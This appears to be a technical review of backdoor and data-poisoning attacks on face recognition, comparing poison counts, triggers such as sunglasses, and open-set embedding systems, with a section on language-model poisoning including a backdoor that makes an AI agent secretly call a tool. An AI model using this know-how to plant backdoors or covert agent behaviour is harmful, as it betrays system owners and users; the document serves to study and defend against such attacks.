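These findings may not carry over to glasses backdoors. Small image changes and the printed eyeglass frames both have to work on a network whose weights are already fixed. The attacker must find a change large enough to exceed *g* for one particular pair but small enough to escape notice. Poisoned training changes the weights so that the trigger overrides the face, which can raise τ above *g* for many pairs at once.

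Li and colleagues also found that, with a size limit of 2, the average success rate was 39.9% when the change had to work on a single photograph. The rate fell to 2.28% when the same change had to work on two photographs of the attacker, and to 0.6% with three. The Chicago sunglasses, by contrast, worked in practically every test photograph on two networks, across ten wearers and ten targets.

Resemblance could still matter for a backdoor with a weak trigger, such as a small piece of tape or glasses that are barely visible in the training images.

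### Targets who look like the trigger

The attack could also be easier if the target's usual appearance resembles the trigger. If the director always wears black-framed glasses, for instance, the network may already link such frames with the director's name, and black glasses might then be an easier trigger than red ones.

The closest evidence comes from *Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026), which used image-editing software to add black or white sunglasses and masks to portraits. The network in this study classified hair colour instead of identifying people. The attacker controlled two of the ten parties that jointly trained it without pooling their photographs.

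White sunglasses made the network mistake black hair for blond 94.1% of the time, compared with 87.9% for black ones. In the opposite direction, black sunglasses worked 96.6% of the time and white ones 93.0%. In both cases, the colour closer to the target class worked better, and the masks showed the same pattern. Herath and colleagues put the advantage at roughly 3 to 7 percentage points.

The effect is consistent but small, and it concerns classes defined by hair colour rather than individual people. Blond-haired people share a visible colour, which is easier to match with a trigger than an individual face is. A target who habitually wears similar glasses would plausibly be slightly easier to impersonate, but Herath and colleagues did not test that.

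### Sex, skin tone and everyday glasses

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to break down the success of worn triggers by sex, skin tone or whether people normally wear glasses. The available evidence comes from older experiments or from different kinds of attack.

Unnervik reports that attacks using the checkerboard succeeded 49% of the time with female targets and 29% with male ones. By ethnicity, the rates were 62% for black targets, 43% for Asian, 27% for Indian and 25% for white. Success varied less with the impostor's group, at 45% for women and 33% for men, and between 37% and 43% for the four ethnic groups.

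These figures are weak evidence of any group difference. Each ethnic group has only four people, and Unnervik assigned the labels by looking at photographs. Results for individual targets had a standard deviation of about 28 points, so an average over four people has a margin of error of roughly 28 points either way. Even the gap between 62% and 25% could easily be due to which celebrities Unnervik happened to pick.

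The number of photographs of each person may also affect the success rate. The four black celebrities had between 134 and 492 each, compared with an average of about 50 in the collection. Attacks with both a black impostor and a black target succeeded 92% of the time, which Unnervik attributes partly to those larger numbers. Overall, attacks within an ethnic group succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 35% for mixed pairs, but attacks within the white group succeeded only 17% of the time. With four people in each group, these results are at most a hint that resemblance helps.

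Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *FIDA*, found very similar success rates across racial groups, but they attacked a network that classifies faces by race, not one that identifies people. They retrained it to classify faces with digitally thickened eyebrows as white. The attack succeeded between 99.08% and 99.74% of the time in each of the four other groups, which left little room for the groups to differ. They also tried pasted glasses, which worked 96% of the time overall, but did not report those results by group.

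They also raise the fairness concern that a backdoor might accidentally misidentify some people more often, because thick eyebrows, beards, make-up and glasses are more common in some groups than in others. They did not measure how often this happens. The Chicago finding that photographs of eyeglass wearers made the sunglasses backdoor more selective also concerns accidental activations, not whether the attack works better for people who wear glasses.

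The ten volunteers in the Chicago study were six white people, three Asian people and one black woman, and three of the ten wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs. Worn sunglasses had a 100% success rate on VGG16 and ResNet50 for every target, so they must have worked for men and women, for all three ethnic groups, and for people with and without eyeglasses, both as wearers and as targets. But one black volunteer and three eyeglass wearers are far too few to rule out differences in a larger population, especially when fewer images are poisoned.

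## How many poisoned images a large training set needs

Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor with 57 images of pasted glasses in a collection of about 600,000 photographs, fewer than one image in 10,000. Wenger and colleagues conclude that an attacker who uses real objects has to poison 15% to 25% of the training data. Their training set was tiny, so although this percentage is more than a thousand times that of Chen and colleagues, it comes to only about 76 to 143 images.

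For anyone training on a large collection of photographs, it matters whether a backdoor attack's success depends on the number of poisoned images or on their share of the collection. If it depends on the share, a firm that collects ten times as many photographs forces the attacker to supply ten times as many poisoned ones. If it depends on the number, the extra photographs give no protection, and gathering them from more people gives an attacker more chances to insert poisoned ones. Success could also depend on the poisoned share of the images filed under the target's name, which can be large even when the poisoned share of the whole collection is tiny.

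### Berkeley and Chicago in the same units

The two papers give the number of people, the number of clean photographs, Berkeley's poison count and Chicago's poison shares. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Berkeley, pasted glasses | Chicago, worn objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,283 | 10 |
| Clean images | about 600,000 | about 428 |
| Poison count | 57 | 76 to 143 |
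| Poison share | 0.0095% | 15% to 25% |
| Target's own clean images, on average | about 468 | about 43 |
| Poisoned fraction of the images under the target's name | about 11% | 64% to 77% |

Between the two columns, the poisoned share of the whole training set changes by a factor of roughly 1,600 to 2,600, and the poisoned share of the images under the target's name changes by a factor of six or seven. The number of poisoned images changes by a factor of 2.5 at most.

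In two smaller experiments, a few dozen poisoned images were also enough. Wenger and colleagues put a yellow smiley sticker on everyday objects such as mugs and backpacks, and trained a network with nine classes and 120 clean images per class. The attack success rate levelled off at around 90% once 5% to 10% of the training images were poisoned. If they held back a fifth of the clean images for testing, as they did with faces, that is about 45 to 96 poisoned images. The other experiment, in *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023), used PubFig, the collection of public figures. Each poisoned image was hidden inside a genuine photograph of the target, so that the poisoned image appeared only when the training program resized the photograph. With 30 such images in a training set of 4,921 (0.61%), the attack succeeded 95.4% of the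 time.

Across these four experiments, poisoned images made up between 0.0095% and 25% of the training set, while their number ranged only from 30 to 143. The counts are close partly because of what the researchers chose to try, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that the count matters more than the share. Chen and colleagues set out to show that a few dozen images were enough. The Chicago team had perhaps 380 photographs per object and needed to keep some for testing, so they could not have tried 5,000. Neither of the main figures is a measured minimum. Chicago's range of 15% to 25% covers six objects, and the sunglasses alone may need fewer images than that.

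Other differences between the experiments also affect the comparison. Berkeley's many names and its acceptance threshold made the attack harder, while pasting the glasses onto the same pixels every time made it easier. The experiments also trained different numbers of layers, and Chicago's training data included the wearers and used rotated and shifted pictures. Nobody can correct for all these differences, so it is better to look for experiments in which one research team enlarged the clean set.

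### From ten people to 500

The Chicago researchers came close to doing this when they added 65 public figures to their ten volunteers. They still poisoned a quarter of the volunteers' photographs, so the number of poisoned photographs presumably stayed at about 143. They don't report how many photographs of the public figures they used. If they used about 82 of each, the average in the OmClic version of PubFig, the poisoned share of the training set fell from 25% to about 2.4%.

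The sunglasses, the bandana and the filled-in tattoo were no less effective, as we would expect if what matters is the number of poisoned images rather than their share of the training set. But the stickers and the white tape did noticeably worse. Diluting the poisoned images tenfold may therefore hurt only weak triggers, although the new targets and the larger number of names may also have contributed.

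This pattern fits the theory by Seddik and Seddik. Under their formula for features that training can adapt, cutting the poison share to a tenth requires a trigger only about 1.8 times as strong. Large dark sunglasses may have that much extra strength, but a strip of white tape may not.

Wenger and colleagues also ran "a few tests" with up to 500 people, replacing PubFig with FaceScrub, a collection of 530 people. The sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%. These tests included more people than any of their others with worn triggers, so it is unlikely that sunglasses work only in small systems with ten people. The tests are weaker evidence about the number or share of poisoned images needed, because the paper does not state the poison count. If it was still 143 and each of the 500 people had 100 clean photographs, the share would have been about 0.3%, but both numbers are guesses.

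For FaceScrub, the researchers also changed the training. They retrained the last five layers instead of two, for 20 passes through the data, with a different optimiser and a learning rate of 0.1. The main VGG16 experiment used a rate of 0.00001, though learning rates for different optimisers are not directly comparable. Letting more layers adapt usually makes a backdoor easier to plant, so the new settings may have made the attack easier while the larger clean set made it harder. A single figure of "above 95%" is not enough to separate the two effects. The researchers reported no FaceScrub results for the stickers or the tape, which would have been more informative because those triggers had already begun to fail at 75 people.

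### What the Berkeley network saw during training

The network processed poisoned images thousands of times during training, although only 57 in 600,000 images were poisoned.

Each pass drew 90 images per person, and Chen and colleagues trained DeepID for 450 passes. Suppose they put the poisoned images in the same pool as the target's own, which the paper does not say explicitly. An average target has 468 clean images, so the 57 poisoned ones make up 57/525 of the pool, and about 10 of the 90 images drawn under the target's name in each pass are poisoned. Over 450 passes that comes to some 4,400 encounters, or 77 for each poisoned image. (The researchers kept the version of the network with the best accuracy on clean test images, so the final one may have trained for fewer passes.)

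The result depends heavily on how many photographs the target has.

| Target's own images | Poisoned fraction under the target's name | Poisoned images per pass | Encounters in 450 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 33 | 14,700 |
| 468 | 11% | 10 | 4,400 |
| 2,000 | 3% | 2.5 | 1,100 |

Adding photographs of other people does not change these numbers. If each of the other 1,282 people had ten times as many photographs, the program would still draw 90 of each person, and about 10 of the target's 90 would still be poisoned. Adding new people would make each pass longer, but it would contain the same number of poisoned images. With this way of training, the total of 600,000 images is almost irrelevant, and the poisoned share of the target's images in each pass (11%) describes the attack better than the poisoned share of the whole training set (0.0095%).

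The program may instead have added all the poisoned images to every pass, on top of the 90 per person. The poison counts match round percentages (0.05% to 1%) of the 115,470 images in a pass, which would be a natural choice under that design. With 57 poisoned images, training would then have used poisoned images 25,650 times in total. On either reading, poisoned images appeared often in training even though they were rare in the collection.

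However, a trigger needs far fewer repetitions when the network's existing features already pick it up well. VGG-Face trained for only 50 passes, so on the pooled reading, its training used the 11 noise images that were enough to backdoor it only about 100 times in total. DeepID's training used its 115 noise images about 8,000 times, with slightly worse results.

At the other end of the range, 1,154 poisoned images would make up 71% of the images under an average target's name. It is doubtful that the system would still recognise the real target reliably. The paper's accuracy figures cannot show whether it would, because each person had only ten of the 12,830 test images. Failing on all ten of the target's images would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

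### The target's own images

Other experiments have varied the size of the target class, though none used faces and worn glasses. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) studies datasets in which a few classes have many images and most have few. It notes that poisoned images dominate a small target class, whereas in larger classes poisoned and clean images are similar in number. It also notes that an attacker who poisons images at random mostly picks them from the large classes, so the network gets little training in assigning triggered images from small classes to the target. In a face system, the glasses would therefore work less well when worn by people with few training photographs.

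*RPP* (2026) reports that poisoning 0.3% of the training images can give a success rate above 95% when the classes are extremely unequal in size. This is another reason not to judge an attack's difficulty by the overall share of poisoned images, since the same 0.3% can be a large or small part of the target's class.

The fraction of the target's images that are poisoned doesn't seem to fully explain how well an attack works. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) reports attacks with a 10% poisoning rate on four target classes of different sizes. These were clean-label attacks, which are harder because the poisoned images must already belong to the target class and are changed only by adding the trigger. If the 10% refers to the target class, as it usually does for such attacks, the counts were as follows.

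| Images in the target class | Poisoned images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 150 | 48.07% |
| 900 | 90 | 43.87% |
| 300 | 30 | 1.66% |
| 150 | 15 | 16.30% |

With the fraction constant, the attack's success rate mostly fell as the number of poisoned images fell. The order of the last two rows shows how much the particular class can matter, and one class of each size is limited evidence. Still, the table suggests that a given fraction of the target's images is not always enough.

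### Why clean images may fail to dilute a backdoor

A simplified calculation suggests when the count should matter and when the share should. Imagine that the network has an internal feature *z* that equals 1 when the attacker's glasses are in the picture and 0 when they are not, and let *w* be the weight that connects this feature to the target's score. With cross-entropy loss, each image the program processes changes *w* by

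η *z* (*y* − *p*)

where η is the size of the training step, *p* is the probability the network gives the target, and *y* is 1 if the image carries the target's name and 0 otherwise. On a clean image *z* is 0, so *w* does not move. On a poisoned image *z* and *y* are both 1, and *w* goes up by η(1 − *p*). After *E* passes through a training set with *m* poisoned images, *w* has grown to roughly

η *E* *m* (1 − *p̄*)

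where *p̄* is the average of *p* over all those steps. The number of clean images does not appear. A million photographs without the glasses cannot unteach the network anything about the glasses.

The number of clean images does matter under some conditions. If the developer trains for a fixed number of steps rather than a fixed number of passes, a larger collection means each poisoned image is used less often, so the backdoor's strength again depends on the share of images that are poisoned. Many training programs also shrink all the weights slightly at every step, so longer gaps between poisoned images give *w* more time to decay. Most importantly for faces, *z* is never exactly 0 on clean photographs of people in other glasses. Those photographs reduce *w* slightly, and a collection ten times the size probably contains ten times as many of them.

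### Language models and 250 documents

The most extensive test of whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training set matters comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models also read far more clean text. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text, each made of an ordinary opening, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoored model was meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They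 trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, while 100 were too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than 20-fold drop that had little effect on the backdoor.

The same thing happened in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to the results is

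success rate = 0.86 · *N*^(−0.86^*m*)

for *m* poisoned examples in a training set of size *N*. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples when *N* is 1,000 and about 34 when it is 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have led to a different equation, so the formula is a summary of their runs and not a law to apply to faces.

The training settings mattered much more than the hundredfold increase in clean data. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples in all to answer in German after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples needed to exceed 80% rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth. In the calculation with *w*, a smaller η also requires a larger *m*, but the increase would be sixteenfold rather than four and a half times. The model also needed more poisoned examples when many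 were packed into the same training step, perhaps because it learns the backdoor through a certain number of successive steps rather than through the total number of examples. Berkeley's program would have spread its poisoned images thinly over hundreds of passes, which would help the attacker if this explanation is right.

The Llama experiment provides only limited evidence about faces because the number of clean examples most relevant to the backdoor always matched the number of poisoned ones. These clean examples were harmful requests without the trigger, each with a proper refusal. The data that grew a hundredfold were harmless questions and answers. The equivalent for the director's door would be to add photographs of people with bare faces, without adding more of the director or of staff in similar glasses.

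A more recent study, *SilentCall* (2026), also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but the threshold was very different. It describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly call a software tool. The 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, each used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor never formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. The backdoor's success rate showed no steady trend as the poisoned share increased. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, which sets the starting conditions of a run.

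The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore near-constant only for a given task and training method. It took a few dozen examples to switch a model's language, 250 documents to make it produce gibberish and about 1,000 examples to plant the tool call. There is no reason to expect the number for glasses to match any of these. The clean data in *SilentCall* also kept the behaviour conditional on the trigger. An attacker who adds more poison than there is clean data risks creating a backdoor that activates without the trigger and so gets noticed.

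Carlini and Terzis (2021) report the nearest equivalent with images in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They attacked networks that learn to match pictures with their captions. To make the network misread one particular photograph, three poisoned copies among 3 million images worked 40% of the time, and 15 copies among 15 million worked 20% of the time. They also tested a backdoor triggered by a small checkerboard patch. With 300 poisoned images, the attack worked equally well as the clean set grew from 50,000 to 3 million images, but with 75 it began to fail at 2 million. This resembles the Chicago results for sunglasses and tape, in that an attack can tolerate much more clean data when it uses well over the minimum number of poisoned images.

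### A theory in which more data allows more poison

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on tolerable poisoned examples that grows with the training set. Suppose the most efficient training method needs *q* clean examples to get a certain prediction right. The conjecture is that any defence trained on *N* examples can tolerate at most *N*/*q* poisoned ones, give or take a constant factor. The intuition is that if *m* of the *N* examples are poisoned, a random sample of *q* will contain *qm*/*N* poisoned ones on average. Once that average reaches 1, even the smallest adequate sample is likely to be contaminated.

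They prove the conjecture for several simplified problems and show that a known defence comes within a constant factor of the limit. The defence splits the training set into groups, trains one network on each and combines their predictions by vote. If 10,000 photographs are enough to train a usable network (an invented figure, about eight photographs for each of Berkeley's 1,283 people), a training set of 600,000 makes 60 groups, and 57 poisoned images could contaminate 57 of them. A set of 6 million makes 600 groups, and the same 57 images could contaminate fewer than a tenth of them.

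At first sight this contradicts the 250 documents, because in one case the tolerable amount of poison grows with the data and in the other it stays put. But the conjecture is about the best possible defence, whereas Souly and colleagues measured ordinary training with no defence at all. Both can be true of the same collection. As it grows, the number of poisoned images that a voting scheme could outvote goes up, and the number that ordinary training will learn from hardly changes. A firm that merely collects more photographs and trains as before gets none of the benefit. (The conjecture's attacker is also stronger, since he knows how the clean data are distributed and can delete examples as well as add them.)

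The conjecture also implies that the tolerable amount of poison depends on how a collection grows. In one of the proved cases, the system can already tell which photographs show the same person and only has to learn each person's name. With *K* people, *q* is then proportional to *K*, so the tolerable amount of poison is proportional to *N*/*K*, the average number of photographs per person. Hiring 200 more employees and photographing each of them 90 times doubles both *N* and *K*, which does not change the tolerance, whereas taking more photographs of the existing staff raises it. Wang and colleagues state the limit for one prediction at a time, so it should be lower for a face in dark sunglasses, which is harder to recognise from clean data, than for a bare face.

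Another result suggests that a large training set may help even without a defence. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, studied attacks that try to lower a classifier's overall accuracy. They tested two earlier attacks on a system that tells handwritten ones from sevens, always with a poison share of 3%. The attacks did less damage as the training set grew, even though the number of poisoned images grew in proportion. On the full set of ten digits, changing the labels of 3% of the images lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and the attack that Lu and colleagues designed lowered it by 1.11 points.

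Making a network misread ordinary sevens is much harder than planting a backdoor triggered by sunglasses. The poisoned images have to outweigh thousands of correctly labeled clean sevens, and each additional clean seven makes that harder. In terms of the earlier calculation, *z* is 1 on the clean images too. A backdoor's trigger is nearly absent from the clean data, so few clean images counteract the poisoned ones.

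*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) tested two attacks that target single predictions without a trigger. It kept the poisoned share at 1% while increasing the training set and the poison count together, and found no consistent trend in how well the attacks worked. It concluded that fixing the percentage is not enough to compare attacks on training sets of different sizes.

### An experiment that would settle the question for faces

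None of these studies kept the number of poisoned images fixed while separately enlarging the clean training set and varying the number of clean photographs of the target. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. It could start with 60 poisoned images and 10,000 clean photographs, including 100 of the target, and then make one change at a time.

| Change | Poison share | Poisoned fraction under the target's name | Expected effect on success |
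|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 37.5% | |
| 1 million clean photographs, still 100 of the target | 0.006% | 37.5% | falls only if the overall share matters |
| 1,000 photographs of the target, still 10,000 in all | 0.6% | 5.7% | falls only if the target's own images matter |

If success stayed the same after both changes, the number of poisoned images would be what matters, at least within that range. The first change should be tested both by adding people and by adding photographs of the same people, because the two differ under the Lethal Dose Conjecture and because adding people gives the network more alternatives to the target. One set of runs should hold constant the proportion of clean photographs that show people in glasses, and another should hold their number constant, to test whether those photographs are what weakens the backdoor.

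The training program needs as much care as the data. With Berkeley's 90 images per person, the target's own photographs will certainly matter but other people's almost certainly won't, so the experiment should also use plain random sampling. It should also compare training for a fixed number of passes with training for a fixed number of steps. Sixty poisoned images may be so much more than sunglasses need that the results are the same in every condition. Repeating everything with 15, 30 and 120 images, and with a weaker trigger such as the white tape, would show where the attack starts to fail. Four counts, three sizes of clean set, three numbers of target photographs and five random seeds make 180 networks per trigger, which is fewer than Unnervik trained for the checkerboard pairs.

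The Chicago photographs would nearly be enough for both the poisoned images and the tests. With about 38 photographs of each volunteer in sunglasses, seven volunteers could supply up to 266 poisoned images. Photographs of the other three, who would be left out of training, could be used for the tests. A last set of runs could compare 20 different poisoned photographs, each copied six times, with 120 different ones. The network would be trained on poisoned images equally often in both cases, so any difference in the results would show whether an attacker needs many different photographs or can repeat a few.

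## Backdoors in systems that compare faces with enrolled photographs

The Berkeley and Chicago experiments attacked closed-set classifiers. The two main studies of backdoors in open-set systems seem to contradict each other, but they counted different kinds of match as a success. Voth and colleagues found that backdoors designed for classifiers work badly when a system has to compare faces, so they developed a new training method for planting backdoors in these systems. Le Roux and colleagues report success rates close to 100% from poisoned photographs alone, but they did not plant a glasses backdoor in the network that produces the embeddings.

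### How a false name can fail to reach the embedding

Many open-set networks learn as classifiers, and the developer discards the last layer, the one that produces the names, before anyone uses the system. During training, this layer holds a list of weights *w*ₖ for each person *k* and computes that person's score from the embedding *e*:

*s*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *e*

If *e* and every *w*ₖ have length 1, the highest score goes to the person whose *w*ₖ is closest in direction to *e*. A poisoned image is classified as the target once its embedding is closer in direction to the target's *w*ₖ than to anyone else's. This kind of training never directly compares the poisoned image with a clean photograph of the target, which is the only comparison the finished system makes.

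Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, so that it represents a direction on a compass, and the training set has three people, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The target is at 0. The classifier labels anything within 60 degrees of that direction as the target, so the network could place the target's own photographs at −50 degrees and faces with the trigger at +50 degrees without any classification errors. After the last layer is removed, the two groups are 100 degrees apart, too far to count as the same person under any sensible limit. A photograph of the second person at 65 degrees would match the wearer much better.

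Adding people to the training set leaves less room for this. With twelve people spaced 30 degrees apart, every image classified as the target lies within 15 degrees of the target's direction, so any two such images are at most 30 degrees apart. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, however. In 512 dimensions, 100 people can all lie at right angles to one another with 412 directions left over, so a classifier can separate them without packing each person's images closely together.

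Training methods for open-set systems deliberately pull images of the same person closer together. ArcFace does this by adding a fixed margin to the angle between an image and its label's direction before computing the loss. In the three-person example, a margin of 30 degrees would push the target's images to within 45 degrees of the target's direction instead of 60. Training would pull the poisoned images closer too, because they also carry the target's name. A method that improves ordinary recognition might therefore also help a backdoor survive the removal of the last layer.

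### Sunglasses on networks trained on up to 100 people

Voth and colleagues trained backdoored versions of four open-set networks (FaceNet, ArcFace, MagFace and QMagFace) to classify between 5 and 100 people, then tested how well the networks' embeddings worked for comparing faces. They used photographs from the LFW and WebFace collections. The triggers were worn sunglasses, pasted sunglasses, a hat, a mask and a red square.

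One experiment used ArcFace trained on 100 people, with WebFace photographs and worn sunglasses. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the system rejected 51.2% of clean same-person pairs and missed 53.5% of the backdoor pairs, in which it was meant to link the sunglasses to the target.

The system rejected genuine users about half the time, and Voth and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone would deploy such a system. The backdoor still worked in 46.5% of the pairs, almost as often as the system recognised a genuine user.

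The comparison also depends on how strict the system is. At a false match rate of 1 in 100, the same network missed 22.9% of backdoor pairs and 32.7% of clean ones, so the sunglasses produced a match more often than a person's own face did. At a stricter rate of 1 in 10,000, it missed more backdoor pairs (81.3%) than clean ones (68.5%).

Worn sunglasses were less effective triggers than pasted ones on ArcFace. With 100 people and a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the network missed 22.6% of backdoor pairs with pasted sunglasses, less than half the rate for worn ones. The MagFace network, however, missed 94.6% with pasted sunglasses and 81.5% with worn ones. The MagFace network with the pasted trigger was also much worse at ordinary recognition, so these figures aren't enough to conclude that either kind of trigger is generally better.

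The high error rate on clean pairs is probably due more to the small training set than to the backdoor. The table gives the ArcFace results for worn sunglasses on WebFace at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

| People in the training set | Clean pairs rejected | Backdoor pairs missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.1% | 77.6% |
| 10 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| 25 | 80.7% | 46.2% |
| 50 | 65.2% | 58.0% |
| 75 | 57.5% | 40.7% |
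| 100 | 51.2% | 53.5% |

Errors on clean pairs fall steadily as the number of people in the training data grows, as expected if a network trained on too few faces can't learn what distinguishes people in general. The error rates are fairly similar for different triggers. With 100 people, ArcFace rejected 52.3% of clean pairs when the trigger was a hat and 65.6% when it was a red square.

Voth and colleagues compare these errors with those of the original networks, which doesn't separate the effect of the poison from that of retraining on a few people. A comparison with a network trained on the same 100 people without any poisoned images would separate them. Le Roux and colleagues provide the next best evidence, because they used a very large training set. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, one of their networks rejected 5.8% of same-person pairs when it had no backdoor and 5.4% when it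 had one. A backdoor therefore doesn't have to damage ordinary recognition in an open-set system.

The number of people explains the backdoor's own failures less well. The share of missed backdoor pairs falls at first and then goes up and down between 25 and 100 people. Each setting has one figure, so some of this could be chance, but there is no clear sign that a few hundred more people would have made the attack reliable.

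### A loss function made for embeddings

Voth and colleagues changed the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that backdoors would work better in open-set systems. They call their method Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, a bachelor's thesis by co-author Dane (2023), describes an earlier version that combines two losses in one function. One keeps the network's behaviour normal when there is no trigger, and the other produces the wrong match when the trigger is present. The attack no longer relies on a false name to move the embedding indirectly to the right place.

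Dane calls the attack highly effective on open-set systems. Like the later study, Dane found that ordinary classifier backdoors did not transfer to these systems. *Backdoor Learning on Siamese Networks Using Physical Triggers* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also proposes a method for networks that compare faces, and tests it on FaceNet.

An attacker who uses Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss has to control the training, because the method adds a term to the formula that training minimises. Someone who slips photographs into a collection can change the images and their names, but not that formula. In the example of the director's door, the employee who collects the photographs could not carry out this attack, but a contractor who trains the network for the firm or a supplier of ready-made weights could. The method is therefore much weaker evidence about the risk of poisoned photographs than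 about the risk of buying a network from someone else.

### One face that matches everyone

The *master key backdoor* had already compromised an open-set system in 2021. It used a Siamese network, which takes two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. The attacker had full control of training, including the images and labels, and trained the network to answer "same person" whenever one of the photographs showed a particular face. The owner of that face could then pass as anyone, including people who had not been in the training data. The attack needs no glasses because the face itself is the trigger.

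Le Roux and colleagues tried a similar attack with a pattern as the trigger, on modern networks trained with large margins. They wanted one triggered face to match many ordinary enrolled photographs. In one version, they added a term to the loss that pulled triggered embeddings towards clean ones. No version of the attack succeeded more than 15.2% of the time, and the highest rates came from the networks that were worst at ordinary recognition.

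Geometry offers a likely explanation. Suppose the embeddings *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ of *n* people all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. For any other embedding *v* of length 1,

(*v* · *u*₁)² + … + (*v* · *u*ₙ)² ≤ 1

If the enrolled people's embeddings *u* have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the squares of their similarities *v* · *u* to any embedding *v* of length 1 add up to at most 1. If a match requires a similarity of at least δ, each match contributes at least δ² to that sum, so *v* can match at most 1/δ² people. With δ at 0.5, that is four people, however large the database. Real embeddings are not exactly at right angles, but a good network spreads them out, so no single embedding is close to everyone's. A network that takes two photographs together as input and is trained to make the final yes-or-no decision need not have this limit.

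### Poisoned photographs in a collection of millions

For their main attack, Le Roux and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only poison data. They used ArcFace and two similar methods, SphereFace and CosFace, to train five kinds of embedding network on MS1MV2, a collection of about 5.8 million photographs of about 85,000 people. They then continued training on data in which 5% of the images contained the trigger and were labeled with the name of one target.

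One trigger was a small square of random pixels in the bottom right corner of the face, and another was a pattern of faint stripes across the whole face. All five networks learned both backdoors, and in tests of the network alone, the attack success rate was at or near 100%.

A success here means that two different people match when both of their photographs contain the trigger. In practice, an accomplice has to enrol wearing the trigger, and then anyone else wearing the same trigger can pass as the accomplice. Someone wearing the trigger at the director's door would have to match a photograph of the director taken in the normal way, and the 100% success rate is little evidence of whether that would work.

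Two triggered faces can also be easy to match without any backdoor. Some tests of the complete system paired an unpoisoned embedding network with a trigger aimed at another component. The table compares these with the poisoned versions, using a small network called MobileFaceNet. One trigger in the table is a brightly patterned mask similar to one that *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) used to attack unpoisoned systems through enrolment.

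| Trigger on both faces | Matches, unpoisoned network | Matches, poisoned network |
|---|---|---|
| Corner square | 2.9% | 97.8% |
| Stripes | 89.6% | 95.3% |
| Patterned mask | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Pasted glasses | 62.5% | not tested |

The comparison is rough, because most of the figures without poisoning come from photographs of spoofed faces, in which the square was relatively smaller. But it shows a large effect of poisoning only for the corner square. The stripes and the mask already made an unpoisoned network rate different people as similar.

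On the five unpoisoned networks, two different people with the same pasted glasses also matched in 23.8% to 80.0% of pairs, compared with 0.5% to 11.5% for the ineffective corner square. This is unsurprising because the software pastes exactly the same pixels around everyone's eyes. Any test of a glasses backdoor in which both photographs contain the glasses therefore needs an unpoisoned network as a control.

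### How few poisoned images were enough

Poisoning five per cent of 5.8 million photographs puts 290,000 under a single name, while the average person in the collection has about 68. Le Roux and colleagues therefore lowered the share of poisoned photographs on MobileFaceNet, using the corner square as the trigger.

| Poison share | Approximate poison count | Success across seven test collections |
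|---|---|---|
| 5% | 290,000 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 29,000 | 99.9% to 100% |
| 0.1% | 5,800 | 96.1% to 99.3% |
| 0.05% | 2,900 | 99.5% to 100% |
| 0.01% | 580 | 0.4% to 4.2% |

The counts are calculated from the size of the collection. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the sudden failure to training in batches of 1,024 images. When 0.05% of the images are poisoned, one appears in every two batches on average, and at 0.01%, one appears in every ten. They suggest that the network forgets the trigger between poisoned images.

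If they are right, the poison share mattered here because it determined how often the trigger appeared during training. But the clean collection stayed the same size throughout, so the number and share of poisoned images changed together, and the experiment can't show which of them set the limit. A few dozen poisoned images are not always enough, since about 580 failed here. At Berkeley, 57 images planted a backdoor, but with a different trigger and a different kind of network.

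The attack also depended on labeling training photographs with false names. When Le Roux and colleagues added the corner square only to photographs of the target and left the names correct, the attack on a ResNet50 network succeeded in at most 2.5% of pairs. The network could already learn to match these photographs to the target's name from the face, so training did little to make it use the square.

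### The rest of the system

Le Roux and colleagues also built 20 complete systems from two face detectors, two anti-spoofing networks and five embedding networks, and tested 15 attack scenarios, each with at most one backdoored network. For each system they multiplied three rates:

survival rate = faces detected × faces accepted as live × pairs matched

With the corner square and a backdoored MobileFaceNet, this came to 99.0% × 20.5% × 97.8%, or 19.8%. The embedding network did what the attacker wanted, but the anti-spoofing network rejected about four in five of the faces with the square on them. It accepted about 96% of ordinary live faces. (The paper lists this figure as a false rejection rate, but it only makes sense as an acceptance rate.)

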